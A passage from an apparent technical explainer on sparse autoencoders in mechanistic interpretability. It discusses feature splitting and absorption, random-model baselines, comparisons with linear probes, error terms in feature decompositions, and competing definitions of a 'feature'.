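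Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, such as "blue" and "square", while a larger one might learn all nine combinations. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both features have the value 1, they add 2 to the penalty. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them, gives the same activations with a value of only √2, or about 1.41.

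For the same reason, a specific feature can absorb a general one. Suppose texts about elephants activate both "animal" and "elephant". If the "elephant" direction tilts to include "animal", the SAE can describe these texts with one feature instead of two. The "animal" feature then responds to dogs and horses but stays at zero for elephants. A reader might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat elephants as animals, because the "elephant" feature now carries that information. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against this inference in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

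Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a *canonical* set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They first compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the same GPT-2 layer. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it was incomplete.

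They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 features in a dictionary. This SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another.

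Results from Gerasimov and colleagues answer part of this criticism. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered much the same subspace, a set of directions that can be combined from a few basic ones. Different runs apparently described the same region of the activations with different axes, as two maps of a city can use differently rotated grids. The researchers also combined the most stable features from many runs into new SAEs, which reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. But they compared SAEs of the same size, so their results don't settle which dictionary size is right.

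### Scores that random models can match

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so that the models had learned nothing. In many settings, the labels of these models' features scored about as well as those from the trained models. The difference in scores was larger for small models.

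A random network still carries information about which word it received, so an SAE can find features for single words, and these are easy to label. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to increasingly varied words, while those in the random models stayed tied to one word or a few. The label scores did not show this difference.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

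| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random version still learned a good deal, since its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. But if the tests measured whether an SAE had found the network's own features, the gap should be larger.

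Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They built the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs recovered almost none.

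Average scores can hide differences between features. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the activations are less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten most frequent features make up 7.8% of the total activation for an input in a typical SAE, and more than 30% in some. Large terms in a sum over learned features may therefore be among the hardest to understand.

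### Comparison with linear probes

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, probes trained on them should need less data and make fewer mistakes than probes trained on raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. With plenty of data, they used a validation set to choose among five standard methods and SAE probes for each dataset. They chose SAE probes for 14 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than when they chose among the standard methods alone. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage when data were scarce, one answer was rare or some training labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

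Results for steering a model are similar. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, where directions taken directly from the activations scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the gap may not be due entirely to the SAE. The survey also finds that some reported advantages of SAEs shrink when researchers use better baselines.

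These results are evidence against using SAEs to detect or control a known concept. But an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas training a probe requires naming the concept and collecting examples first.

### Two exact sums for one prediction

Suppose the rest of a network, with its nonlinear parts frozen, multiplies the activations x by a list of weights u. An SAE then turns the output into a sum over features:

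u · x = u · b + Σᵢ fᵢ (u · dᵢ) + u · e

The term e = x − x̂ is the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The coefficient of feature i is u · dᵢ. If u is the same for every input, so are the coefficients, and only the feature values change. The sum is then easier to reuse for other inputs than most instance-wise linear equations. Ge and colleagues use a similar property of transcoders. With attention fixed, the weight that connects an earlier feature to a later one is the same for every text.

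Including the error term makes the equation exact for any dictionary. Earlier sections showed that the same features can have many exact sets of coefficients, and here the features can differ too. Suppose a layer's first value represents "blue", its second represents "square", and the weights are (3, −1). For a blue square, x = (1, 1) and the output is 2.

| Dictionary | Active features | Contributions | Output |
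|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | "Blue" and "square" | +3 and −1 | 2 |
| Combinations | "Blue square" | +2 | 2 |

Only the first sum shows that the shape counted against the prediction.

Changing a feature and checking the output cannot help choose between the two dictionaries if the later computation is linear, because each dictionary correctly predicts the effects of its own edits. Subtracting "square" from the activations raises the output to 3, as the first sum predicts, and subtracting "blue square" lowers it to 0, as the second predicts. A dictionary can fail this test only if the later computation includes nonlinear steps.

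Even then, a successful edit does not prove that the network normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a pathway that had been dormant. Conversely, a network may have a backup for a feature it does use, so removing the feature changes nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend leaving the error e in place during an edit, since removing it can change the output by itself.

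Brevity does not settle the matter either. The second sum has fewer terms, but naming one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits, the same as naming one of three colours and one of three shapes. If the description must also include the dictionary, the first sum has the shorter description, because its dictionary contains six directions instead of nine. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it would contain 200 directions instead of 10,000.

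Agreement across inputs is more informative. With the first dictionary, a reader who knows the coefficients of "red" and "square" can predict the output for a red square without having seen one, whereas the second dictionary requires a separate coefficient for "red square". This favours the first dictionary if the network adds up colour and shape. If the network has learned a special response to blue squares, the six coefficients will give the wrong output for them, and the combined feature is justified. A good test would fix the coefficients on some inputs and check them on new combinations, including ones produced by interventions.

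If two dictionaries still give different explanations, a reader can use what the explanations have in common. In both sums in the table, colour and shape together contributed 2. The subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggest that groups of unstable features could be combined in the same way, though the explanation would be less detailed.

### The part that no feature explains

The error term u · e acts like an intercept that changes with the input, so it can leave a large part of a prediction unexplained. Ge and colleagues call such errors "uninterpretable leaf nodes" and remove them before looking for the features behind an output, but other research suggests the errors help the model's performance.

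Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations with smaller errors. Leask and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in GPT-2 with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained, on a scale where 0 is the performance with the activations set to zero and 1 is the performance with them unchanged. The score was 0.915 with a dictionary of 768 features and 0.980 with one of 98,304.

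These are averages, and a small error in the activations can still account for most of a single prediction. Suppose x is (10, 1) and the SAE reconstructs (10, 0). The squared error is about 1% of the squared length of x. If the output weights are (0.1, 2), the features contribute 1 and the error contributes 2, so the features don't explain two thirds of the output. An explanation of a prediction therefore needs to report the error's contribution, even when the reconstruction score is good.

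### What counts as a feature

Researchers disagree about what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should find. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features.

On one view, a feature is something inside the network that affects its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure need not be a single direction, and one concept may have several. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features that together represent the days of the week in a circle, so the meaningful unit may be the group.

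Others define a feature by what it represents. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes it as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. Elhage and colleagues considered limiting the term to properties that people understand, but a network that predicts protein structures might use a chemical pattern nobody has understood yet. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Some researchers similarly hoped that an SAE with a large enough dictionary would reveal the true features, but the combined features that Leask and colleagues found are evidence against this.

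*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats these two views as separate senses of "feature". The "vehicle" is the structure in the network, and the "content" is what that structure represents. Label scores test a claim about content, while editing experiments test whether the vehicle has an effect, so a feature can pass one test and fail the other.

On a third view, features are whatever gives the shortest accurate description of the activations. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks consist of features or features are only a convenient description, but they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than a convenience. To judge whether an SAE was working, they first tried an information-based measure, but they found no single measure that satisfied them.

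How to judge between two dictionaries depends on which view of features one takes. If features are structures the network uses, at most one dictionary may be right about "blue square", even if no available experiment can show which. If features are patterns in the data, blue, square and blue square can all qualify, provided the network encodes them. If features are only a short description, two dictionaries that are equally short and accurate are equally good.
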